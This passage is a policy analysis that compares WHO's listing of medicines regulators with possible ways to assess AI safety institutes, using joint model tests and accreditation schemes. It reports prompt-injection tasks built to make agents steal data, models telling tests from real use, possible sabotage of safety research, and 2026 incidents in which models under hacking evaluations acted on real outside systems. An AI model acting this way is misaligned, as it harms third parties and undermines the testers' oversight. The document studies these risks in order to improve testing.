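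Participants in the study liked that WHO bases listings on evidence and holds every listed authority to a minimum standard. One thought that countries could write the list into their laws as the basis for reliance. This praise is weak evidence, because WHO or the organisations themselves selected the participants, and staff of the department that runs the scheme wrote the study.

The criticisms are more informative, because neither the authors nor most participants had much reason to exaggerate them. An official in one of WHO's regional offices said the differences among level 3, level 4 and a listing were unclear, and was not convinced that people understood how listings would support reliance or purchasing. The authors attribute some of the confusion to the ascending numbering of the levels, which leads people to assume that regulators at level 4 are the most competent.

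Some governments use the levels to decide which regulators to rely on. Toh and colleagues report that Singapore's agreement with Uzbekistan covers reliance based on Uzbekistan's recognition of level 4 regulators. This does little harm here because Singapore's regulator has also passed the performance evaluation. But a country with the same rule could rely on a level 4 regulator whose reviews WHO's experts had never read.

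Buyers had trouble with listing by function. One United Nations official called it the biggest challenge, because purchasers have to keep track of which functions each authority is listed for. The study recommends a searchable database. Another participant defended the approach, saying that no small agency can do everything equally well. This seems right, and the information is useful enough to keep even if it is awkward to look up.

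The WHO official who spoke of pressure from politicians and manufacturers linked it to efforts to promote local production. The study does not report that this pressure ever changed a result, but the pressure is a good reason to publish enough of each evaluation for outsiders to check the conclusion. The study recommends making the assessment reports public and studying the scheme's impact after three years of operation. The first impact study would have been due in 2025, but none seems to have appeared.

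### Do higher levels go with better medicines?

If the grades measure what WHO intends, medicines on sale should fail quality tests less often in countries whose regulators have higher grades. No published study appears to have tested this for listings, and the evidence on maturity levels is indirect.

*Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* (Rusatira, Dorado Novoa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of relevant data. It combined 123 studies that chemically tested medicines for malaria and for mothers and children, collected in 34 African countries. The studies covered 36,069 samples, and the pooled estimate of the failure rate was 17.9%. Most of the failures were substandard medicines, for example with too little of the active ingredient, and relatively few were fakes.

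Five of the countries with many studies have reached level 3. The years in the table come from *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* (Vandy, Samai and colleagues, 2026).

| Country | Reached level 3 for medicines | Estimated share that failed | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 2020 | 23.6% | 13.3–35.4% | 32 |
| Nigeria | 2022 | 21.0% | 13.1–30.1% | 32 |
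| Rwanda | 2024 | 5.7% | 0.8–13.8% | 9 |
| Ethiopia | 2025 | 5.5% | 1.4–11.5% | 15 |
| Tanzania | 2018 | 5.2% | 0.4–13.2% | 12 |

Ghana's failure rate is more than four times Tanzania's, although both countries have the same grade. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has not reached level 3, had a failure rate of 29.3%, not far above Ghana's.

The grade may still be meaningful despite these results. The studies appeared between 2010 and 2025, so researchers probably collected many of the samples before these countries reached level 3. Ethiopia's low rate comes almost entirely from years when it had a lower grade. The studies also tested different medicines in different ways. Drugs that make the womb contract to stop bleeding after childbirth failed 43.9% of the time, while HIV drugs hardly ever failed. Studies in which researchers posed as ordinary customers found more failures, perhaps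 because sellers did not know to give them better stock.

A failed sample is also weak evidence about the regulator's reviewers. A medicine may leave the factory in good condition and then degrade in a hot warehouse, or a smuggler may bring it in without any regulator having reviewed it. Failure rates depend on the whole system, especially inspections and market surveillance.

Rusatira and colleagues did not test whether maturity level predicts failure, but they call for evaluations of what happens when countries move up a level. A good evaluation would sample the same medicines from the same kinds of shops before and after a country reached level 3, and over the same period in similar countries that had not moved up.

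Without such studies, it is easy to assume what the grade means. Vandy and colleagues label the risk of poor-quality medicines as high at levels 1 and 2, moderate at level 3 and low at level 4. They did not derive these labels from measurements, and they had no African data for the low-risk category because no African country has reached level 4.

There is also little evidence that benchmarking improves regulators. *Benchmarking Drug Regulatory Systems for Capacity Building*, a review by researchers at the University of Macau, covered 43 studies and six documents published between 2005 and 2022. It concludes that evidence of benchmarking's effect on regulators' capacities "remained underreported". Benchmarking can still change procedures, as when Singapore's evaluation led to new sampling in pharmacies, but such changes don't necessarily benefit patients.

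### When two regulators review the same drug

A more direct way to judge reviewers is to compare their work with other reviewers' assessments of the same drug. Officials from the EMA and the FDA did this for 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. According to the EMA, the two agencies agreed on more than 90% of decisions.

Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that in eight cases the FDA at first turned down a drug that the EMA approved, but later approved it too. In one case it was the EMA that changed its mind. In the end they disagreed about only two drugs, which the EMA approved and the FDA did not.

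Agreement of over 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because companies rarely apply unless they expect to succeed, so agencies approve most applications. If two agencies each approve a share *a* of applications and their decisions are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on a share *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If both approve 95%, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance.

The reasons for the decisions are more convincing. The officials found "remarkable similarity" in the scientific problems the two agencies raised about the same applications, much as both had questioned the background rate of infection for lenacapavir. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it was mostly because the company had sent it data that the EMA already had. Many of the early disagreements therefore arose because the agencies had seen different evidence.

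The two agencies reach their decisions separately, but they have joint working groups on subjects such as cancer drugs and statistics, and they can advise companies together while a drug is still in development. Some of their agreement may therefore come from shared assumptions, including any mistaken ones.

Competent reviewers can also disagree about the same evidence. When the FDA and the EMA made different decisions, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients taking it in a trial made fewer hospital visits on average than those on placebo. The EMA's committee concluded that the main study did not show this benefit.

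Regulators probably agree less often where the evidence is thin. Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, studied 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA was the first to grant, on preliminary evidence, between 2019 and 2023. By January 2025 the EU had matched 28 of these approvals, Australia 20 and Japan 15. Most of the trials had no comparison group. The EMA often used later data than the FDA or based its approval on a broader group of patients.

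The researchers counted a drug as not approved whenever they found no record of approval, so the EU did not necessarily reject all eight drugs. Some companies may never have applied. Still, regulators can be expected to disagree about such applications. Citeline's *New Oncologics Overwhelmingly Approved In US Before EU* quotes Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, on the "inherent degree of subjectivity" in drug reviews. He said that the more problems an application has, the more regulators' decisions are likely to differ.

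FDA compared its decisions on generics with the EMA's for 2017 to 2020 and found 95% agreement. It did not check whether companies had sent both agencies similar data, so the figure has the same weakness as the one for new drugs. The generics study also lacks the comparison of reasons that makes the earlier study useful.

These comparisons don't test the listing, because every regulator in them is now on the list. To test it, someone would have to compare how often listed and unlisted regulators find the serious problems in the same dossiers. A regulator such as Ghana's might do as well as some of those on the list. The studies do give some independent support for trusting the FDA and the EMA, but none for most of the smaller European agencies.

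### Singapore's extra applications

Companies filed 227 new drug applications in Singapore in 2022 and 2023, and 315 in 2024 and 2025. Toh and colleagues present this rise of nearly 39% as one of the measurable improvements that followed their agency's listing in October 2023.

The number of applications shows how attractive companies find a regulator. Sound reviews could attract them, but so could speed, predictability or leniency. Applications to Singapore might well have risen too if its reviewers had started to overlook serious flaws.

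The listing may not have caused the rise in applications. More companies were including Singapore in their first round of applications worldwide. Applications through Access, a group in which Singapore's regulator shares reviews with those of Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, were also growing quickly. For drugs approved through Access, the median time between a company's first application elsewhere and its application in Singapore was 347 days shorter than for other drugs. The comparison also includes no regulator without a listing, so it cannot show how many applications Singapore would have received if it had not been listed.

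There is better evidence that the listing has affected reliance. Egypt's 2024 guideline and South Africa's 2025 guideline allow their regulators to use the assessments of WHO-listed authorities. This shows that other regulators trust the list, as WHO wanted, but it doesn't show whether that trust is justified.

### Indonesia after the contaminated syrups

In 2022 children in Indonesia died after taking contaminated medicinal syrups. Three years later WHO listed the country's regulator, BPOM. At first sight, the listing looks like a serious failure.

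But WHO's December 2025 listing of BPOM is for its regulation of vaccines, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia becomes first developing country with WHO WLA status*. It does not cover how well BPOM oversees syrups, so the deaths do not contradict it. Nor did they contradict BPOM's earlier level 3 grade, which was also for vaccines only. There was also no listing to re-evaluate in 2022. BPOM told WHO of its interest in one only in March 2024, according to WHO's *Performance Evaluation Report*, and took the streamlined route.

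The case shows why the scope of a listing matters and how easily people can overlook it. The headline of WHO's announcement referred to listed status "in medical products regulation", and the opening paragraphs said that Australia's and Indonesia's regulators had both met WHO's highest standards in that field. A purchaser who stopped there could reasonably assume that WHO had vouched for BPOM's work on medicines.

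The same agency regulates both kinds of product, under the same leadership and presumably with some of the same procedures. A regulator that missed poisoned syrups might therefore have weaknesses that also affect vaccines, although there are fewer vaccine makers and regulators usually check every batch of vaccine.

Some independent evidence about Indonesia's medicines comes from *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines* (Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues, 2024), for which researchers collected 1,274 samples of five common medicines from the internet and from randomly chosen outlets in seven districts. They estimated that 4.4% were substandard nationally, according to *Making intersectoral stakeholder engagement in medicine quality research work*. BPOM's own inspections had found 4% in 2022. The researchers concluded that BPOM's market surveillance was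 working well. BPOM's staff were relieved but later questioned whether five medicines could represent a whole country.

They were right to be cautious. The laboratory checked whether each sample contained the right drug in the right amount, released it properly and was consistent from one dose to the next, but none of these tests is designed to find a toxic contaminant. A country could have a low rate of substandard medicines in such a survey while a few lethal syrups were on sale. To judge whether BPOM has fixed the weakness that the deaths exposed, someone would have to examine how it now checks syrups and their ingredients, which a vaccine evaluation is not designed to do.

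### The FDA after 2025

When WHO listed the FDA in May 2024, it praised the agency's consistent commitment to continuous improvement. The following year, the FDA cut staff and began restructuring. Pharmaceutical Technology's *MHRA reconfirmed as WHO biologics partner amid US withdrawal* reported that senior figures were leaving, including Peter Marks, who had headed the centre that reviews vaccines.

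The United States formally left WHO on 22 January 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Formal U.S. withdrawal from WHO is decried as ‘scientifically reckless’* (2026) reported. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* states that the government had stopped funding WHO and withdrawn all US personnel, and would deal with WHO only to complete the withdrawal.

Leaving WHO does not make the FDA's reviewers less competent. It also does not seem to rule out a listing, since WHO has listed the regulator of Liechtenstein, which is not a member. But it may make it much harder for WHO to find out how good the FDA's reviews are. The listing is due for renewal in 2029, and WHO would normally need the FDA's documents and staff time to renew it.

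The loss of staff is more directly relevant to the quality of reviews, but how much it matters depends on who left and whether the FDA has replaced them. The agency can lose press officers without any effect on its reviews, but losing experienced statisticians or vaccine specialists could make it less able to spot a flaw like the one in Gilead's background rate.

WHO's policy requires it to re-evaluate an agency if a change raises enough doubt, but there is no public sign that it has begun to re-evaluate the FDA. WHO also does not appear to have said whether the cuts or the withdrawal affect the listing. The FDA was still on the list in August 2026. WHO's prequalification guidance of June 2025, published after the restructuring had begun, also kept the FDA among the ten exempt agencies.

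WHO may have looked into the matter privately and found no cause for concern. It also has strong reasons to hesitate, because many purchasing rules depend on FDA approvals, and publicly re-evaluating the regulator of a country that had just left WHO would look political whatever the result.

WHO is also poorly placed to detect a decline in the FDA's reviews. The FDA qualified for the abridged route, so WHO may have no scored set of FDA reviews from 2024 to compare with newer ones. WHO's prequalification team could notice a change during its work, but it no longer requires the FDA's full reports.

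Regulators with their own experts can check the FDA's reviews without waiting for WHO. The FDA publishes many of its reviews, so these regulators can compare recent ones with the EMA's reports on the same drugs, as FDA and EMA officials did for 2014 to 2016. A regulator without such experts has only the listing to rely on, and the evidence behind the listing dates from before the cuts.

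## How is it decided today which AI safety institutes to trust, and who could assess them?

WHO's list has no counterpart for AI safety institutes. A government that wants to rely on another country's tests of an AI model has to judge the testers by their reputation, their publications and its own relations with their country. No institute has a long record, since the oldest, the United Kingdom's, opened in November 2023.

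### What the institutes can do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It tests some of the most advanced models before their developers release them, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. A medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds its dossier. The institute doesn't approve models, so it depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

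In autumn 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure the models were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Any country relying on the UK institute would therefore also depend on the US government to let the institute see the models.

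The American institute is in a weaker position at home. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US Department of Commerce explains that the latest name follows a presidential order of 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

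CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". WHO's assessors expect a medicines regulator to be independent of manufacturers, so they would probably question the independence of a tester that also defends its country's industry abroad.

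The centre's independence from politicians is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings, and outsiders cannot easily rule this out while the reports stay unpublished.

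The EU's AI Office is the main exception to the rule that institutes have no legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, and the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself.

Less is public about the smaller institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya's has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing resources of its own. Several others have recently published advice on how to test. The Canadian institute, for example, argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons or hacking. Withholding these details is sensible, but it makes the most important tests the hardest for outsiders to check. Institutes could partly solve this by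 sharing full reports in confidence, as medicines regulators do.

Published evaluations sometimes overlap. The American and British institutes have both assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. The British testers found that GLM-5.2 and another recent Chinese model had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. A government with its own experts could compare the two institutes' assessments of GLM-5.2, much as officials compared the EMA's and the FDA's reviews.

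### A network with ten members

In November 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The United Kingdom now coordinates the network.

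The network completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose questions, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can. The network does not appear to have a test for joining, or to check how competent its members are.

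The network resembles the ICH, which also brought together authorities from mostly rich countries to agree on technical methods and had no mandate to vouch for any of them. Kenya is the network's only African member and the only one that isn't rich. A buyer who treated membership as a mark of quality would repeat the Global Fund's shortcut of 2002, and would have the same trouble if the network admitted many new members, as the ICH did after 2015.

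The network differs from the ICH in several ways. Drug companies had seats in the ICH, whereas AI companies only attend some of the network's meetings. The regulators that founded the ICH had been approving medicines for decades, so a purchaser could at least look at their records. But the network's guidance concerns the testers' own work, while the ICH mainly agreed what companies should submit. An institute that followed the guidance would probably test better, although nobody seems to check whether members follow it.

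The network's members have also tested the same models together, and the results are the best public evidence of how their work compares.

### When three institutes tested the same model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same public sets of questions to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported on these tests in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

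On school maths problems, Singapore's testers first scored the model at 89.9%, while the British testers scored it at 94.8% and the Americans at 96.4%. The three teams exchanged code and read one another's records to find out why their scores differed. They had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning, and their software picked out the model's final answers in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

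The gap was wider on a reading test that included some unanswerable questions:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The score combines how many of the model's answers were correct with how many of the correct answers it found. The teams had written different instructions to see how much difference this made, and the Americans had spent longer refining theirs.

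A government that had seen only Singapore's first maths score would have underestimated the model, because technical settings had lowered the score. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same kind of error could make a harmful model look harmless. The reading test shows that a low score can also mean the testers made less effort. Criminals may try hard to get the most out of a model, so for dangerous abilities the most useful score is probably the highest that any competent team achieves.

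This exercise came close to a test of the institutes, because the three teams worked separately before comparing results. But only three institutes took part, and the network chose easy, public questions to try out the process of joint testing.

### Two larger exercises

The network published two more exercises in 2025. Adan and colleagues looked for later ones and found none.

| Results published | Models | Main tasks | Members that ran models |
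|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Singapore, UK, US |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK |
| July 2025 | Several, not named | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages, and hacking | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK |

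For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, another AI model graded the answers, and people from the members' institutes then checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

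The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, an Indian language. Often the model gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the AI grader detected only the warning.

Human graders also disagreed with one another. In one case a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident. The person grading the Chinese version counted this as a successful attack, but the person grading the English version did not. Canada's graders noticed that a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* without permission was harmless by their standards, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada. Two institutes that apply different laws or definitions of harm can therefore report different results without either making a mistake.

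A second part of the exercise tested hacking. The British institute ran about 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks on Mistral Large. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that the members had agreed beforehand how to instruct the model, so they didn't have to reconcile their results later.

The third exercise tested agents, meaning models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the request was innocent but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data. One agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%.

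These figures are less precise than they look. If the tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once. Grading adds more uncertainty. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient.

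For the hacking part, the British, European and Australian testers used 119 tasks, starting from the same settings and then varying them. Changing the agents' instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. One model reached its text limit on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped. In the first exercise, by contrast, a text limit had contributed to the wrong score. Testers need to be able to recognise when a setting matters, because no fixed rule would have been right both times.

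### What the joint tests say about each institute

These exercises provide limited evidence about which institutes are good at testing. After the first one, members mostly divided up the work or agreed on common settings. This makes it easier to learn about the models but removes many of the differences that would show whether one institute tests better than another.

Nor did anyone know the correct results in advance, so agreement between institutes did not prove that they were right. The American and Singaporean institutes are probably both correct if they agree that a model gets about 96% of maths problems right. But several institutes using the same method could all miss that a model can break into a bank's network, and their agreement would look just as convincing.

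The exercises left out some of the institutes' most important work. None covered biological or chemical weapons. The first two used models that were already publicly available, so they did not show how well an institute can examine a new model in the few weeks before its release.

The exercises also reveal much more about some members than others. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. They found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya's staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks. Canada's staff did much of the language work and helped analyse the hacking results. Both institutes may be able to run tests well, and the records do not show whether they chose their roles or lacked the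 means to do more. But a state considering either as a source of evaluations has little evidence to judge it by.

The United States took part in only two of the exercises, so the public evidence of how its testers perform alongside others predates most of the staff changes at its centre.

### Could the network assess its own members?

The institutes and the companies they test know the most about testing AI models, so the network would be a natural place to find assessors. Members could send staff to visit one another, as European medicines agencies do in their benchmarking programme. Several institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which would make it easier for visitors to follow their work.

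The network would need a new mandate to assess institutes, since its current purpose is to improve methods. Its independence would be limited. If other countries relied on a listing, institutes would have a reason to hide their weaknesses, a problem the European programme avoids. The British institute would be especially awkward to assess, because it coordinates the network, helped lead all three joint exercises and wrote software that its assessors might use.

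The United States might accept such a scheme if it helped design it. NIST (2026) said the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement. China would have little reason to accept grades from a group it does not belong to. Inviting China to join would be difficult while the American centre's duties include assessing the AI systems of "adversaries".

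### Laboratory accreditation

National accreditation bodies already check whether testing and calibration laboratories are competent, using the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. European medicines laboratories also audit one another against it. When a laboratory applies for accreditation, the accreditation body sends assessors to examine its staff, equipment, methods and records, and to watch tests. The laboratory has to show that its methods work and estimate the uncertainty of its results. Where possible, it also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories, for example in a proficiency test, where the organiser already knows the correct result.

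Accreditation covers only the tests the laboratory has listed, so a laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in water but not bacteria. This resembles WHO's listing by function, but is more specific. An AI institute could seek accreditation for tests of hacking ability without claiming expertise in biology.

The accreditation bodies also check one another. Those that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, under which they treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The signatories include the United Kingdom's accreditation service (UKAS), China's national body and several American ones. No other candidate starts with an arrangement that bodies from both the United States and China have already joined. The arrangement could give the two governments a common basis for judging whether a laboratory works properly,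 though it would not oblige either to believe the other's findings about a model.

Accreditation bodies are usually more independent of the laboratories they assess than the network is of its members. NIST's American accreditation programme is an exception, because NIST also runs CAISI. CAISI could avoid this conflict by using a private American accreditor.

The main difficulty is finding people with the expertise to assess AI testers. Accreditation works best for tests with settled methods, and in the first joint exercise, good teams differed by more than nine points on a simple reading test. Laboratories can get their own methods accredited by showing that they work, but AI testers often have to invent new ones for each generation of models. Much of their work is also open-ended, such as trying many ways to make a model misbehave. Accreditation bodies would have to recruit experts who could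 judge such work, and many of those experts work for the institutes, the testing firms or the AI companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri have proposed something similar for private firms. The British institute would help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. This would give the government a list of suppliers and help the firms win other contracts. They concede that the institute would need a wider mandate. Their plan also leaves open who would check the institute itself. If UKAS checked it against the same requirements, the institute would have helped write its own test, as Singapore's medicines regulator did in part.

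### The United Nations or the OECD

An international organisation could assess AI safety institutes as WHO assesses medicines regulators. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A body with a mandate to oversee AI could also assess the institutes that test it, though oversight does not necessarily include this.

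A new UN body would take time to produce its first assessments. WHO took nine years to get from its 2014 mandate to its first listings, even with its earlier experience of benchmarking. The new body would lack that experience and would have to borrow testers from the institutes it was assessing, much as WHO borrows assessors from medicines regulators. It would be independent of any single government, but all of them could put pressure on it, and WHO staff already feel such pressure.

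China has long favoured the UN as a place to discuss rules for AI and would probably accept a UN assessor more readily than the others. The United States is unlikely to accept one, since it has left WHO, and CAISI's mandate to resist foreign regulation suggests that CAISI would not welcome UN assessors in its offices.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a system for sharing chemical safety tests that is a useful precedent for AI. Members accept one another's tests if the laboratories follow agreed methods and quality rules. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and teams from other countries evaluate how well it does so. Some countries outside the OECD have also joined. A version for AI would suit governments that do not want an international body inspecting their institutes directly.

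But the chemicals system depends on detailed test methods that countries have agreed over many years, and AI testers do not yet have equivalents. The United States is a member of the OECD and might find the OECD easier to accept than the UN. China is not a member and would probably want a say in the rules before it trusted the results.

### Private evaluators and proposals to accredit them

Private organisations such as Apollo Research also test advanced models. Their staff could judge an institute's work, and a government could hire them to do it. But they have no public mandate, and they depend on AI companies for access to models and sometimes for fees. They may also compete with the institutes for staff and influence. The United States might accept an American firm's opinion of a foreign institute, but China would be unlikely to let an American firm examine its testers, and the United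 States would be even less likely to let a Chinese firm examine its own.

Private evaluators have begun to set standards for their own work. Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations. Under it, evaluators should have enough access to the model, computing power and time, and should be free to choose their methods and present their results. The British institute would have had difficulty meeting the access condition during its 17 days without new American models. These conditions are necessary for a good evaluation, but a poor evaluator could meet all of them.

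The most developed proposal for accrediting evaluators is for a US federal clearinghouse. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that it accredit private auditors against minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees into the system, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to them. Companies now either test their own models or choose who tests them, so an auditor who finds too many problems may not get hired again.

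The proposal is for firms, and the US government would oversee the clearinghouse, so it could hardly assess foreign institutes or give a convincing opinion of CAISSI. But its method of assigning auditors would be useful in an international scheme. An institute that could not choose its assessors would find it harder to get friendly ones, and the assessors would have less reason to please it.

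## What would a test of an AI safety institute's competence have to contain?

WHO first benchmarks how a medicines authority is set up, then evaluates its work. These two steps could be adapted into criteria for assessing AI safety institutes, but nobody appears to have published such an adaptation, so the functions, requirements and scores in the two tables below are only an illustration.

### An illustrative scorecard

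| Function | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Independence from developers | No tester owns shares in a company whose models they evaluate |
| Access to models | Agreements let testers examine models before release, with safeguards switched off |
| Test design | Testers check whether a model can tell a test from real use |
| Drawing out full ability | Testers try several ways of instructing, equipping and training a model, and record each attempt |
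| Secure running of tests | Software watches each test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope |
| Reporting | Reports state what access the testers had and what they could have missed |
| Follow-up of incidents | Staff investigate, warn anyone affected and publish an account |

An independent AI safety institute still has to work with developers, because its testers need their models and often their technical help. Medicines regulators are in a similar position. WHO's fact sheet on independence allows them to do scientific research, provided it doesn't conflict with their duty to regulate, and stresses good communication with industry. An assessor of an AI institute could ask whether a company can change or delay a finding, which matters more than how often the company and the institute meet.

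Good test design includes making tests realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examined how easy it was to tell automated audits of coding models from real work. When the researchers gave the auditing software real instructions, tools and code, its average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Companies own most such material, so an institute with poor access may also have less realistic tests.

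The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has provided an example of candid reporting. It tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research and found none, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this.

Suppose an institute has 20 requirements to complete in each function: six at levels 1 and 2 combined, ten at level 3 and four at level 4. The table shows how many it has completed.

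| Function | Levels 1 and 2 (of 6) | Level 3 (of 10) | Level 4 (of 4) | Level of the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to models | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Test design | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Drawing out full ability | 6 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Secure running of tests | 6 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Reporting | 6 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Follow-up of incidents | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

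The institute has started on every unfinished requirement except watching its tests as they run, which is a level 3 requirement. Under the GBT, a function cannot reach level 3 if work on any level 3 requirement has not started, so secure running is at level 2, although the institute has completed as much there as in independence. The weakest function sets the overall level, so the institute is at level 2 even though it has completed 124 of 140 requirements, or 89%.

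If the institute now began a project to build the monitoring, its score for that requirement would rise from 0 to 0.25. Provided it planned to finish the remaining level 3 work within a year, its rating for secure running and its overall rating would both rise to level 3, but its tests would be no safer. WHO's standard route to listing avoids this problem because an authority has to complete every requirement up to level 3. An AI scheme should probably demand the same for secure running from the start, since a single unmonitored test can harm outsiders.

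The overall level would also mislead a state deciding whether to trust the institute's report on a model's hacking ability. The report's reliability depends mostly on test design and on drawing out the model's full ability, and the institute is at level 4 in both. A developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model would care more about the area where the institute is at level 2. An assessor would help both the state and the developer by publishing all seven levels.

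The weakest-function rule works badly for access. When the White House asked companies to keep new models from the British institute, the institute had worse access for 17 days, but its testers were as competent as before. It would make more sense to state in each report what access the testers had than to lower the institute's grade for it.

### The 2026 incidents and secure testing

To find out how much damage a model could do, testers often switch off its safeguards and give it powerful tools. In 2026 several models under test reached real systems outside the test environment.

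On 28 July the British institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the open internet, directed at real people and organisations. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access, which was common practice, but had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

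Companies had similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had got into three organisations' systems during tests involving an outside contractor's environment. Anthropic later explained that the testers had told the models that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

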